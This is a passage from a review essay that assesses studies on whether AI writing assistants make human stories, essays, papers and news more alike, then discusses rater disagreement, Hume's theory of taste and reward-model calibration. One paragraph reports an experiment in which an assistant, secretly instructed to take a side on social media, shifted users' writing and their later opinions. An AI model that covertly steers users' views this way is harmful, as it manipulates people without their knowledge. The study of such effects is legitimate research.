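At least one large experiment had the opposite result. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, showed more than 800 people example ideas and then asked them for unusual uses of everyday objects. When the examples included AI ideas, people's own ideas became more diverse as a group, but their average creativity didn't change. Holzner and colleagues included this study in their comparison of people with AI, but not in their average for variety.

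Participants in this experiment saw AI ideas scattered among human ones and then came up with their own, while Doshi and Hauser's writers could ask for an idea to develop into a story. This difference could explain the result. Even a model with a narrow range can widen a pool of human ideas by adding some that people rarely think of, but the pool would become narrower if the model's ideas replaced most of the human ones. The researchers argue that their setup resembles how many people now come across AI ideas. That is plausible for someone scrolling through social media but less so for someone who asks a chatbot for a plot.

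*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared two creative aids. Some participants used ChatGPT, and others used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice for artists. Different people's ideas were more alike in the ChatGPT group, although each person's own ideas were about equally alike with either aid.

If the similarity arises because different people get the same suggestions, giving them different suggestions should reduce it. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 story plots that a model generated under ten personas. As its title indicates, varying the personas reduced the similarity, so the loss of variety in the original experiment depended partly on how the researchers had set up the model.

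### Do incentives or a second assistant help?

Participants in online experiments often have little reason to improve on a model's first suggestion, while a novelist or a college applicant may have a strong reason to stand out. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether paying people for originality would change how they used AI.

In the first experiment, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had to try GPT-5 mini at least once but could otherwise use it as they liked, and the other half wrote without it. Within both halves, some people competed for bonuses for the most original submissions, while others earned a bonus if their work met a standard of technical quality.

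In the story experiment, 91 percent of people with access to the model asked it for at least one complete draft, as did 83 percent in the other experiment. These drafts were very similar to one another, and many of the stories began with the narrator waking up. But people rarely submitted them unchanged, and their edits and further requests restored much of the lost variety.

AI users who competed on originality produced more varied work than those paid for quality. The difference was statistically significant only in the camera experiment, though the stories showed the same pattern. Even the AI users competing on originality produced less varied work than people writing alone. They kept using the model but copied less of its text. In the story experiment, they spent up to 50 percent more time writing their requests, with no comparable gain in variety, so their own edits probably contributed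 more to the variety than their requests did.

The two conditions differed in their instructions as well as in payment. Jo and Raghavan told the originality group to imagine a competition with thousands of entries and the quality group to imagine an assignment for a writing class. The instructions alone might have produced some of the difference in results. In the story experiment, everyone had up to five minutes to plan without AI, which may have preserved some variety in the plots.

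Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, varied the number of assistants instead. Participants had five minutes to write each of two pieces, one creative and one argumentative. One group wrote alone, a second got short comments from either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and a third got comments from both models, each in a different role. For the creative piece, one model commented on imagination and voice, and the other on craft and structure.

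Writers with one assistant had more similar ideas than writers working alone (average similarity 0.748 versus 0.735). With two assistants, the similarity was 0.737, almost the same as with none. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the pair preserved more variety than the single assistant, but the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.065). Their design also doesn't show whether any benefit came from having two models or from giving them different roles. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

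Padmakumar and He traced the similarity in their experiment to text that the model had written. The small increase with one of Kumar and colleagues' assistants, which gave feedback instead of continuing the text, suggests that comments alone can also make people's ideas more alike. Kumar and colleagues had to exclude about 41 percent of the people they recruited, probably because automated programs had submitted many of the responses.

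### The stage at which a person contributes

Some writing systems now give AI most of the work and people only one part. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested which part a person should do. They divided story writing into planning, drafting, and two rounds of review and revision. Each contributor saw the prompt and the previous contributor's work, then passed on their own. The study collected 427 story versions, with contributions from 333 people.

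Independent raters found stories written entirely by AI more creative than those written entirely by people, but the AI stories were less varied. The researchers then gave people one stage of the work and left the rest to AI. People who planned or revised the stories added much more variety than people who drafted or reviewed them. Human planning kept the creativity ratings at the level of the all-AI stories, but human revision lowered them.

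The variety that people added by planning survived all the later AI stages. One reason may be that AI tended to keep and elaborate what was already in a story, while people more often removed or transformed it. An unusual human plan would therefore reach the final version largely intact. A person who drafted a story from an AI plan, however, had already inherited its plot.

This fits the other story experiments. Doshi and Hauser's writers got their ideas from a model and wrote the sentences themselves, and their stories were more alike than stories written without AI. The evidence for planning is promising, but it comes from only about two dozen complete stories in each condition, and all the contributors had been asked to make the story as creative as possible.

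### Neutral essays and lost voice

Writers may care more about whether their essay expresses what they think than about whether it resembles other people's. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they wanted. Of the people with access, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves and 27 used the model extensively to generate text.

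The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9 percent higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This increase is relative, so if 30 in 100 essays were neutral without AI, about 51 in 100 would be with heavy use. When the researchers plotted the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays also formed a tight cluster, while the light users' essays were spread out much like those of people without AI.

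Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone. Someone satisfied with the result has little reason to change how they work, even if they notice the essay doesn't sound like them.

However, participants with access chose how much to use the model. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness might be more likely both to let the model write for them and to end up with a neutral essay. Only access was randomly assigned, so a fair test of its effect would compare all 55 people who had it with the 45 who didn't. The reported comparison leaves out the light users and can't show how much of the difference the model caused.

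A second part of the study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with experts' comments and the students' own revisions. They then gave three models the same drafts and comments. The students made small changes that moved their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes in a common direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the country wasn't ready for self-driving cars because the advantages didn't outweigh the drawbacks. In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits.

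No student saw or could reject these edits, so they show what a model does to a draft when nobody intervenes. Which features become more alike can also depend on the request. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), AI rewrites of 1,375 student essays varied 70 to 78 percent less in how they held together, but more specific instructions increased the variation in depth of argument.

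### Does the similarity persist after people stop using AI?

De Rooij and Biskjaer report that the effect may carry over to later tasks without AI, but Dolan notes that this finding rests on a small group of studies. One experiment that followed people after they stopped using AI, *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), had 61 university students do two creative tasks a day for a week. They listed uses for an everyday object and proposed features for a product. Everyone worked alone on the first and seventh days. On days two through six, 31 students used ChatGPT while the other 30 continued alone. A month later, the students listed uses for a sponge, again without AI.

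The table shows the average similarity of the uses that students in each group listed:

| Day | Students who never used ChatGPT | Students who used it on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2–6 (average) | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Most of the added similarity disappeared when the students stopped using ChatGPT. The gap between the groups fell from about 0.13 to 0.03 on day 7, then rose to 0.06 on day 30. Liu and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as a lasting effect. But a habit left over from ChatGPT would more likely fade than grow, so chance or the choice of a sponge may explain part of the increase.

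Other measures are inconclusive. When the researchers plotted the ideas, the two groups' ideas covered equal areas on day 7, but the former ChatGPT users' ideas covered a smaller area on day 30. For the product task, the similarity on day 7 was 0.62 for former users and 0.60 for the others, and the researchers did not repeat that task on day 30. The very small *p*-value they report for day 30 may overstate the evidence, because each student's ideas appear in many of the pairs.

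Liu and colleagues also report that the students' gains in creativity disappeared without ChatGPT. Their results mostly support this, but one table shows a significant advantage in novelty for former users on day 30 (*p* = 0.038), while they report none in the text. A convincing test of persistence would need many more people and several different tasks at each follow-up.

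## Is writing outside the laboratory becoming more alike?

Outside the laboratory, people decide for themselves whether to use AI, rather than being assigned at random as they can be in an experiment, and they often don't say whether they used it. Most studies therefore compare texts from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They have found changes in stories, college essays, scientific papers and news, but it's harder to tell how much of the change AI caused, or whether the change goes beyond style.

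### Stories, local news and abstracts

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven collections. They followed three of the collections month by month from January 2018: 318,490 stories from r/WritingPrompts, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from the preprint server arXiv.

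The researchers scored each text on five features of complexity, such as how many different words it uses and how far apart grammatically linked words are, then calculated how much the scores varied among the texts from each month. They did not measure how similar the texts were to one another. A horror story and a love story can get the same scores, so if the variance falls, vocabulary and sentences are becoming more uniform, but plots may not be.

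To look for an effect of ChatGPT, they fitted this model to the monthly variance *V*:

$$V_m = a + b\,\text{Time}_m + c\,\text{Onset}_m + d\,\text{Post}_m + \text{error}$$

Onset changes from 0 to 1 when ChatGPT is released, and Post counts the time since then. So *b* is the trend before the release, *c* is any sudden jump at the release, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards. The researchers also used a program to estimate how many texts AI had written each month. They then used a Granger test to check whether adding past AI use to the variance's own history improved predictions of the variance.

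| Collection | Trend before release | Jump at release | Change in trend afterwards | Did AI use predict the variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | falling | not significant | downward | yes (*p* = 0.036) |
| Reddit stories | not significant | not significant | downward | yes (*p* = 0.002) |
| Patch news | rising slightly | sharp drop | downward (*p* = 0.049) | no (*p* = 0.114) |

The trend turned downward or steepened in all three collections, but the details are weaker evidence that ChatGPT was the cause. The only sudden drop was in Patch's articles, where AI use did not predict the variance. Few local reporters are likely to have changed how they wrote within weeks, so a change at Patch itself, such as a change in who contributed, is at least as plausible an explanation. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT's release.

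The Reddit prediction is fragile because the test used the previous 20 months of both series, which meant estimating about 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. Also, 59 of the 83 months came before ChatGPT, when most of the stories the program flagged were probably false alarms.

A second test gives clearer evidence that models can reduce this kind of variety. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase a text or correct its grammar. They report that rewriting reduced the variance of complexity by 21 to 50 percent, with the largest drop when Llama rephrased the stories. But when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, so the effect depends on the model and the request.

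The rewritten texts mostly kept their content. In 87 percent of cases, the embedding similarity between the original and the new version was above 0.95. Four of the paper's authors also compared 20 pairs of stories and rated nearly all of them as very similar in meaning. But high similarity does not rule out a changed claim, as when Claude Haiku reversed a student's conclusion about self-driving cars in a grammar edit.

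The other four collections paired texts with facts about their writers, such as age or personality. Programs trained to guess these traits from the original texts were about six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten ones, though still better than chance. On the rewritten texts, they also guessed more often that a member of Congress was a Democrat, male or older. Some of the loss in accuracy may have occurred because the programs were trained only on original texts, so a program trained on rewritten texts might do better.

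### More words, fewer ideas

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) measures words and ideas separately in personal statements from 372,793 college applicants, some written before ChatGPT's release and some after. The later essays used more varied words, but the sentences within each essay were closer in meaning, and so were whole essays by different applicants.

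In an invented example, one applicant writes that volunteering "illuminated" the value of listening, another that an injury "unveiled" it, and a third that a family move "crystallized" it. The essays use different verbs to express the same lesson. Moon and colleagues call this combination "semantic disjunction" and had preregistered their prediction of it. An earlier version of the study, *Impersonal Statements*, found the same pattern among 83,160 applicants.

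The team also ran three controlled experiments to test whether AI could produce this pattern. Using AI made words more varied and ideas less varied, including in essays by applicants from the main study. The experiments suggest a reason. People who use more varied words when writing by themselves tend to express more varied ideas, but this association was weaker or even reversed in the models' writing.

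Raters nevertheless found the later essays more creative. Moon and colleagues found that the more varied wording raised the ratings more than the less varied ideas lowered them. Doshi and Hauser's readers saw only six stories each, so they might have objected to the sameness if they had seen more. But in Moon and colleagues' study, wording still affected ratings more than ideas did when raters, both human and AI, considered many essays together.

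A reward model trained on such judgments would learn to favour a rich vocabulary, but it probably wouldn't learn to lower an essay's score for drawing the same lesson as many others. Training on its scores could then make wording more varied while narrowing the range of ideas, as happened with the stories from Olmo 3's Think line.

That explanation has not been tested. Moon and colleagues did not train a model on their ratings, and most of Olmo 3's change came during SFT, before preference training. Raters who score an essay's creativity may also judge differently from raters who choose the better of two responses. And the preference for varied wording seems to conflict with typicality bias, since unusual words usually make a text less predictable.

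### Scientific articles and the vocabulary of news

Scientific articles may be converging in content as well as style. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (Liu, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes an analysis of more than 400,000 articles in the Web of Science database. After ChatGPT's release, researchers published more articles each, and the articles became more similar in both content and language. However, many disciplines also began to study language models after 2022, and this shared subject would have made their papers more alike in content even if no one had used AI to write them.

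Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for words that AI overuses in online news. Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences in each language from 2020 and 2021, cut them in half and had GPT-4.1 mini complete them. The score for each word *w* compares how often it appeared in the model's endings with how often it appeared in the original ones:

$$\text{LPR}(w) = \log\frac{\text{share of model endings containing } w}{\text{share of human endings containing } w}$$

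In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones, making it more than 300 times as common in the model's endings, for a score of 5.75. Verbs with a similar meaning were also overused in 23 other languages, and words for "importance" and "innovative" were overused in almost as many.

Juzek then counted how often the 20 words the model most overused in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1 percent more common on average, while words that the model and people had used equally often became 4.5 percent less common. The increase was 89 percent in Romanian, 71 percent in German and about 26 percent in English. But the overused words became rarer in eight languages, including Persian (33 percent) and Japanese (30 percent).

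The average increase depends on the length of the list and falls to 9.9 percent with the 50 most overused words. The list also reflects one company's models. The word ranking for Claude Haiku was close to GPT's, with a correlation of 0.85, but the correlation for Gemini was only 0.46.

More frequent use of a few words doesn't show that articles have become more alike. A report on a flood and one on a football match remain very different even if both now use the word "emphasize". Juzek cites a 2025 study of English news in which Fitterer and colleagues found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenization. Juzek also says the results don't mean languages are becoming more similar overall.

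### What else changed after 2022?

A simple comparison of texts from before and after ChatGPT can't separate its effect from the effects of other changes around the same time. For college essays, one such change was the US Supreme Court's June 2023 decision, which ended race-conscious admissions but allowed applicants to write about how race had affected their lives. *College essays change for the worse* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, describes and criticizes the practice of bringing up race or ethnicity in application essays to improve the chances of admission.

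If many applicants began to write about their identity, their essays could have become more similar without AI. That might also help explain why the changes were strongest among minority applicants, but it doesn't obviously explain why words became more varied at the same time. Moon and colleagues' experiments show that AI can produce the whole pattern. They can't show how much of the change in real applications came from AI, because that depends on how many applicants used it and how.

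The earlier period in Juzek's study falls in the Covid-19 pandemic, which dominated the news. The mix of news sites in the collection also changed from year to year, and Juzek had no record of which site each sentence came from. The comparison words partly control for these problems, since a general shift in the news should affect them too. Juzek also had data back to 2012 for ten languages. Some of the overused words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, but their use rose faster after 2022, so the pandemic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Juzek suggests that AI amplified existing habits, but describes the evidence as correlational.

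A comparison group can help rule out some other causes. *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) compares the change in style among authors who are not native English speakers with the change among native speakers, whom earlier research had found less keen on ChatGPT. If some measure of style rose by five points in the first group and two in the second, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be three points. Any influence that affected both groups equally would cancel out. But the estimate is too low if native speakers also used ChatGPT, and it is wrong if the two groups' styles would have changed by different amounts without ChatGPT.

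*The Behavioral Signature of GenAI in Scientific Communication* (2025) found an abrupt, lasting change in the style of economics abstracts after ChatGPT's release that earlier trends did not explain. It also notes that authors had no control over the release but chose whether to use ChatGPT. Users and non-users may therefore differ in other ways, which makes them harder to compare. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (Cong and Zhu, 2025), which examined more than 627,000 papers, found that adoption varied widely by discipline, gender, native language and career stage.

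### Guessing who used AI

Cong and Zhu had to infer AI use from the texts themselves, as did Sourati and colleagues. Sourati and colleagues used Binoculars, a program that flags text as AI-written if it is unusually predictable to a language model. On benchmarks, it detected more than 95 percent of AI texts and wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of human ones. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works on texts that a person and a model wrote together, which may be the most common kind.

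Predictability is also related to vocabulary, so the estimate of AI use is not fully independent of the complexity scores. Sourati and colleagues respond that they compared two different quantities, the overall share of predictable texts and the spread of complexity. This reduces the problem, but a general shift toward plain, conventional prose could still affect both.

Researchers can also estimate the share of AI-modified text in a whole field without classifying individual papers. Liang et al. (2025) treat a field's word frequencies as a mixture of human and AI frequencies, and find the share of AI text that fits best. They checked the method on test sets based on 3,000 papers from before ChatGPT, with known shares of AI-modified text from 0 to 25 percent, and the error was consistently below 3.5 percent.

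Identifying AI-assisted papers by the words they share works well for measuring adoption, but it can't establish homogenization, because any papers selected this way will share words. The method also can't distinguish an author who picked up "delve" from colleagues from one who pasted in a paragraph from ChatGPT.

### From style to ideas

The evidence so far doesn't support inferring a change in ideas from a change in style. When Sourati and colleagues had models rewrite texts, the texts became more uniform in complexity but mostly kept their content. The applicants' essays, however, became more varied in wording as their ideas converged.

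*How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) found the opposite trend in essays for online courses. The ratio of different words to total words fell from an average of 0.617 before ChatGPT to 0.577 at least a year after its release. "Delve" and "foster" became about ten times as common. The ratio also tends to fall as texts get longer, so it can change even if a writer's vocabulary doesn't.

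Even if the ideas in people's writing are converging, their thinking may not be. Adam Green, a neuroscientist who co-wrote the admissions study, told Design Observer (2026) that "suddenly everyone's life got a lot more similar". The applicants' lives presumably hadn't, but they may have chosen different experiences to write about, or drawn more conventional lessons from the same ones, because a model suggested it or because they believed admissions officers wanted it.

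*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that uniform text may also constrain public debate and reinforce dominant ways of reasoning. Liu describes an experiment that gives some evidence that a slanted writing assistant can change opinions. Researchers secretly instructed an assistant to favor or oppose social media, and it influenced both what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey weeks later. Ordinary assistants have no such instruction, so their influence might be weaker or push different people in different directions.

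### Writers who avoid sounding like a machine

The trend may also limit itself. Liu cites Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, who thinks globalization has reduced diversity on some large-scale measures, such as the number of languages, while new cultures keep emerging on a smaller scale. Liu also reports that people want to be distinctive, especially when they fear readers will mistake their writing for a machine's, and that more of them now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

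Some of the evidence on vocabulary fits this. Juzek cites research suggesting that the best-known AI words may become less common once they attract public attention, although other words that models favour continue to spread.

Writers can also avoid ChatGPT's typical words more easily than its typical ideas. A writer can learn from one article that "delve" sounds like ChatGPT and replace it in seconds. But an applicant who reads only their own essay can't tell that thousands of others end with the same lesson, and more unusual wording may even make readers think the essay is more creative.

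## When readers disagree about writing, is anyone wrong, and do reward models notice?

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement between raters as chance. If most raters prefer one poem and someone picks the other, the model handles that choice the same way whatever the reason for it. But the reason affects what a developer should do with the choice, because a rater who wasn't reading provides no information about the poems, while a rater with unusual taste may share it with thousands of users.

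### Four reasons to disagree

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a wedding toast, and two raters disagree about which of two toasts is better. One rater may have clicked without reading. One may have missed that the first toast strings together stock phrases, which an experienced speechwriter would notice at once. They may have understood the request differently, with one imagining a few words in a pub and the other a speech to two hundred guests. Or they may have read carefully, noticed the same things and imagined the same wedding, but one prefers jokes and the other sentiment.

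| Source of disagreement | How to recognise it | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Raters contradict their own earlier choices or finish implausibly fast | Discard the judgments |
| Skill | Raters change their minds when someone points out what they missed | Train raters or hire experienced ones |
| Reading of the request | Raters agree once the request gives more detail | Clarify the request, or accept an answer for each reading |
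| Taste | Raters still disagree after all these checks | Record who prefers what |

Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to reduce. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of literary passages of about 150 words each. Two of the first 15 participants spent less than ten seconds on a pair, so the researchers discarded their answers and added attention checks for later participants. Only one of the next 48 failed. The remaining 60 people still agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, so obvious carelessness can't explain most of the disagreement. Attention checks don't catch people who read the passages but choose on a whim.

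*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of when Malaysia became independent to show that people can read a request differently. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Both are right, but about different events. The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge AI responses to 107 requests about local life and values. Three people saw each request with three responses, and each could accept as many as they liked. For 79 percent of the requests, a majority accepted more than one response.

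Chua and colleagues conclude that training on a single winner discards valid answers. But participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of requests would still have had two or more responses with majority support. So the result shows that people often accept several answers when the form lets them, but it isn't evidence that they read the requests differently. Participants' written reasons, some of which refer to local customs or practical concerns, are better evidence of that.

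### Hume's practised judges

In his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", the philosopher David Hume observes that people don't really treat all judgments of taste as equal, even though the view that beauty exists only in the perceiver's mind seems to imply that nobody's taste can be mistaken. Hume agrees that beauty is not a property of the work itself. But he says that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is as absurd as claiming that a molehill is as high as a mountain.

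Hume explains this by saying that some qualities in a work naturally please people, but many readers fail to notice them. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste the wine from a large barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom, which accounts for both tastes.

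Hume argues that some people are better judges of writing than others. A good judge has sound sense, fine perception, practice, wide experience of other works for comparison, and freedom from prejudice. Few people have all five qualities, but when those few agree, Hume takes their joint verdict as the standard of taste. As evidence, he cites works such as Homer's, which have pleased readers in very different countries and centuries.

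But Hume concedes that even good judges will sometimes disagree, because temperament differs from person to person and customs differ between periods and countries. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume considers such preferences blameless and thinks no standard can decide between them. In the example of the toasts, he would say that the rater who overlooked the stock phrases was mistaken, but that the one who loved jokes and the one who loved sentiment were not.

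### The relativist reply

A relativist can accept that some readers notice more than others. The key proves that the wine tasted of leather, but not that leather makes wine worse. Similarly, a critic can show that a story is full of clichés, but a reader who sees them and enjoys the story anyway has made no mistake. On this view, one text is better than another only by the standards of some group of readers.

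Relativists also suspect that Hume's argument is circular, because we might identify good judges by their liking for good books. Hume has a partial answer, since anyone can check how much a critic has read without asking which books the critic admires. It is harder to show that well-read critics agree because they perceive the same qualities, since a similar education alone might explain their agreement. Chung and colleagues point to the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and other theorists who argued that culture and social position shape taste. In one of his own examples, Hume thought it as absurd to put John Bunyan on a level with the essayist Joseph Addison as to put Ogilby on a level with Milton, but many later readers have preferred Bunyan.

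The philosopher Jerrold Levinson has asked why people who aren't ideal critics should care what ideal critics enjoy. One answer is that critics may have discovered pleasures that other readers could learn to share. That is a good reason to take a course in poetry, but a weaker reason to follow a critic's taste when writing a toast that someone needs by this evening.

The two views lead to different choices of raters. A developer who agrees with Hume would hire a few practised readers and follow their joint verdict, recording disagreement only where it comes from temperament or culture. A relativist would recruit the kinds of people who will read the model's writing and keep different groups' judgments separate. Neither view supports pooling the choices of whoever signed up. Hume would object that most of those people are poor judges, and a relativist that the pooled score may not match any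 actual group's taste.

### How much taste do readers share?

Psychologists have tried to measure how much of taste is shared. A simple version of their approach splits the rating that reader *i* gives to text *t* into parts:

$$Y_{it} = \mu + a_i + b_t + c_{it} + e_{it}$$

Here μ is the overall average, and $a_i$ shows how generous the reader is in general. The shared part, $b_t$, is how much readers as a group like the text. The private part, $c_{it}$, is how much more or less this reader likes it than the others do, and $e_{it}$ covers carelessness and passing moods. The shared portion of taste is then

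$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(b)}{\operatorname{Var}(b)+\operatorname{Var}(c)}$$

Researchers can't tell personal taste from carelessness unless the same person rates the same item at least twice. If the person expresses the same preference both times, it is probably taste.

In 2006, the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp found that private and shared taste mattered about equally in judgments of facial attractiveness. In 2018, Edward Vessel and colleagues found that people shared more of their taste in faces and landscapes than in buildings and works of art. This suggests that private taste could matter more for stories than for faces, but neither study tested literature.

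Averages can make taste look more widely shared than it is. If the ratings of any two readers have a correlation of ρ, the average ratings of two separate groups of *k* readers should have a correlation of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With a ρ of 0.14, the average scores from two groups of 25 readers would have a correlation of 0.80. A developer could get similar average scores from a new group of raters even though the individuals in each group hardly agree with each other.

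Chung and colleagues have some of the most direct evidence on literature. Their 60 readers each judged 100 pairs of short passages, mostly by human writers, including old novels, modern fiction, poems and Reddit stories. Three people judged each pair. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

Kappa is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The average was 0.14, and scores for groups of readers ranged from about −0.02 to 0.38. If readers had only two options and picked each half the time, a kappa of 0.14 would mean that two readers agreed on 57 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

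Low agreement could come from personal taste or from inconsistent choices. If it comes from taste, a reader's earlier choices should help predict later ones. Chung and colleagues trained a separate small model for each reader on 90 of that person's choices, and these models predicted the remaining choices with 75.8 percent accuracy. A model trained on the majority's choices predicted the majority's choices with 67.7 percent accuracy.

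That comparison is weaker evidence for stable private taste than it looks, because the way the researchers chose the results inflates the gap. They trained each model for ten rounds, tested it after every round and kept the best test score. Each personal test had at most ten pairs. If someone guessed at random on ten pairs, the best of ten independent attempts would average about 74 percent. Each test of the pooled model had about 200 pairs, and the best of ten random attempts at that size would average only about 55 percent. The rounds of training aren't independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but the gap between 75.8 and 67.7 percent may still come largely from the difference in test size.

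### Do experts and general readers like the same writing?

Hume's theory predicts that practised readers will agree with each other more than other readers do, and will notice things that others miss. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 expert readers and 516 general readers judge the same texts. The experts had trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing, and the general readers were college-educated. Both groups compared pairs of excerpts, each up to 450 words long and in the style of a well-known author such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. An MFA-trained writer had written one excerpt in each pair, and an AI model had written the other.

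Some of the AI excerpts came from ordinary chatbots with detailed instructions and examples. Others came from versions of ChatGPT that the researchers had fine-tuned on an author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt, with the percentages for instructed chatbots worked out from the study's odds ratios, and how much readers agreed about quality:

| | Experts | General readers |
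|---|---|---|
| Chose instructed AI for quality | 27% | 57% |
| Chose instructed AI for likeness to the author | 29% | 51% |
| Chose fine-tuned AI for quality | 58% | 70% |
| Chose fine-tuned AI for likeness to the author | 74% | 80% |
| Agreement on quality, instructed AI (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement on quality, fine-tuned AI (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

A reward model trained on the general readers' preferences would tend to score ordinary chatbot prose above that of trained writers, while one trained on the experts' preferences would tend to do the opposite. The experts preferred the fine-tuned models' work in blind comparisons, so they weren't hostile to AI writing in general.

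Experts agreed with one another much more than general readers did, as Hume would expect. Like the kinsmen who tasted the key in the barrel, they were also apparently responding to something measurable that other readers missed or didn't mind. When the excerpts came from instructed chatbots, experts were less likely to choose text that an AI-detection program scored as more obviously machine-written, while general readers hardly penalised it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16 percent of this effect among experts.

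A relativist could answer that the study doesn't show whether general readers missed the clichés or didn't mind them. To test this, researchers could point out the clichés and ask those readers to choose again. If they changed their minds, that would support Hume. The experts had also written the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own, so they were comparing AI prose with the work of people who had similar training. That training could explain both their agreement and their preference. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar gap in agreement, but its figures for experts match so closely that it probably uses the same judgments.

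Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suggest that differences between readers explain why some studies favour AI stories and others favour human ones. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotion. They trained a separate model for each reader to predict that reader's preferences from these features. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes develop, varied rhetoric and the story's emotional course.

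However, the experts and non-experts had read different stories. In one dataset, for example, 68 business students judged film synopses by ordinary writers and a small model, while in another, six critics judged synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4. A feature can matter more in one dataset simply because it varies more among the stories there. Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence that the readers themselves differ, because both groups judged the same excerpts.

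### Twenty-five opinions on every response

Most preference datasets have too few judgments of each text to show how readers disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected many more for Infinity-Chat, their dataset of open-ended requests. For each of 50 requests, they had 25 people rate each of 15 model responses from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. They also had 25 people compare each of ten pairs of responses per request, which gave another 12,500 judgments.

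Jiang and colleagues measured how divided the raters were by calculating the Shannon entropy of their answers, which is also the basis for the effective number of ideas. Entropy is 0 bits when all 25 raters give the same rating and reaches its maximum of about 2.32 bits when five raters choose each of the five ratings. Many comparisons had high entropy, and for some pairs the answers were spread almost evenly over all the options.

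Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the ratings are. If 13 people give a poem a 3 and 12 give it a 4, the entropy is about 1 bit. If 13 people give another poem a 1 and 12 give it a 5, the entropy is the same, even though those readers disagree much more.

Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from six highly ranked reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score was the probability it assigned to the response. Scores from all three kinds of model followed the human averages less closely when the comparison was limited to responses of similar quality, or to responses with high disagreement. Pairwise comparisons showed the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current models are poorly calibrated for responses that divide people.

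### Why the correlations would fall anyway

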